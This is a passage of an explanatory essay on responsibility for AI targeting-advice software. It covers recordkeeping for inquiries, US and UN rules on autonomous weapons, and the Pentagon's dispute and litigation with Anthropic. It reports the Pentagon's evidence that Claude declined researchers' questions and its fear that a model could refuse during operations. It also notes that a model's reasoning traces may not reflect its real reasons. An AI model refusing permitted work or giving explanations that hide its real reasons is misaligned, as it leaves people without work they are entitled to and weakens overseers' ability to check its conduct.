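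The reply is also less convincing when a system changes gradually, as in the river example. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's rule would require one accountable person for each strike. The headquarters in that example might well name the duty officer, although the commander who set the 80% threshold had much more influence on the result. A better rule would also require a named person to approve every change to a threshold, time limit or review procedure.

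### Records an inquiry would need

An inquiry can assign responsibility this way only if the armed forces record more than the final approval.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The source and date of each entry about the target, with later changes | Whether the information was out of date and who could have known |
| The software version, the score and the threshold on that day | Whether the software or the policy had changed |
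| A copy of what the reviewer saw | Whether warnings and other explanations were visible |
| When the reviewer opened and approved the file, and any alerts dismissed | How much checking was possible |
| Who set the threshold, the time limit and the procedure | Who accepted the risk of error |
| Rejected targets, and findings after strikes | How often the software and its reviewers were wrong |

The last row matters because one strike cannot show whether an error was rare, or whether the analyst ever rejected a recommendation.

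The readable reasoning traces that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want would help less than the other records, because a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. Investigators would need to compare the trace with the inputs. Someone would also have to keep the records and the old model. If a contractor's update overwrote that model, nobody could rerun the case to see whether a corrected building record would have changed the score.

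### What Congress and the United Nations have made binding

American legislation on autonomous weapons consists mainly of duties to report and test. Congress requires notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 and, under the defence authorisation act for 2025, periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The act for 2026, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could cover advisory software, but none of these provisions sets a minimum review time for a recommended target or requires a record of who set the threshold.

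For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to test. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the provision was only in the Senate's bill and was not yet law in October. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to prepare for a similar command by October 2027.

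International talks have concentrated on weapons too. In 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons, agreed to set up a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its latest mandate, from 2023, was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block it. Any elements it agrees on would not be binding until governments had negotiated and ratified a treaty. The United Nations' *New Agenda for Peace* also called for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reports that states had not met the main goals, partly because they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

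A large majority of states want to go further. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for both but opposed another in 2025. In December 2024 the Assembly also passed a resolution on military AI in general, which is more relevant to advisory software. These resolutions are not binding. The ICRC has supported a new treaty since 2021 and wants it to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

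### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Because there are so few binding rules, contracts can determine how the armed forces use a commercial AI model. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* notes that the label usually applies to foreign threats.

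The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that it presented evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Trump's June memorandum made this position general policy by directing agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

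Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. It later warned that the ruling against it exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Current law is also a reason to want a limit in the contract, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can revise it. A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes could therefore permit more each time the policy changed.

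Neither limit would have covered the cases of software advising on targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow Claude to suggest 1,000 targets for people to approve in a morning, and the two sides apparently did not fight over how Anthropic thought people should review such suggestions.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon's two designations relied on different laws. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California found the designation under that law unlawful and retaliatory, and permanently blocked it. The second law covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that manipulation did not require malice, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of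 Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but the dissenting judge thought that it did.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the court still found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm worries that the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The majority's concern that a model could fail during an operation is reasonable. But nearly every software supplier trains, updates or maintains its product, so the ruling gives the Pentagon considerable power over companies that want to limit how it uses their products.

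On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can use the second law to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while the California order blocks it from using the first.
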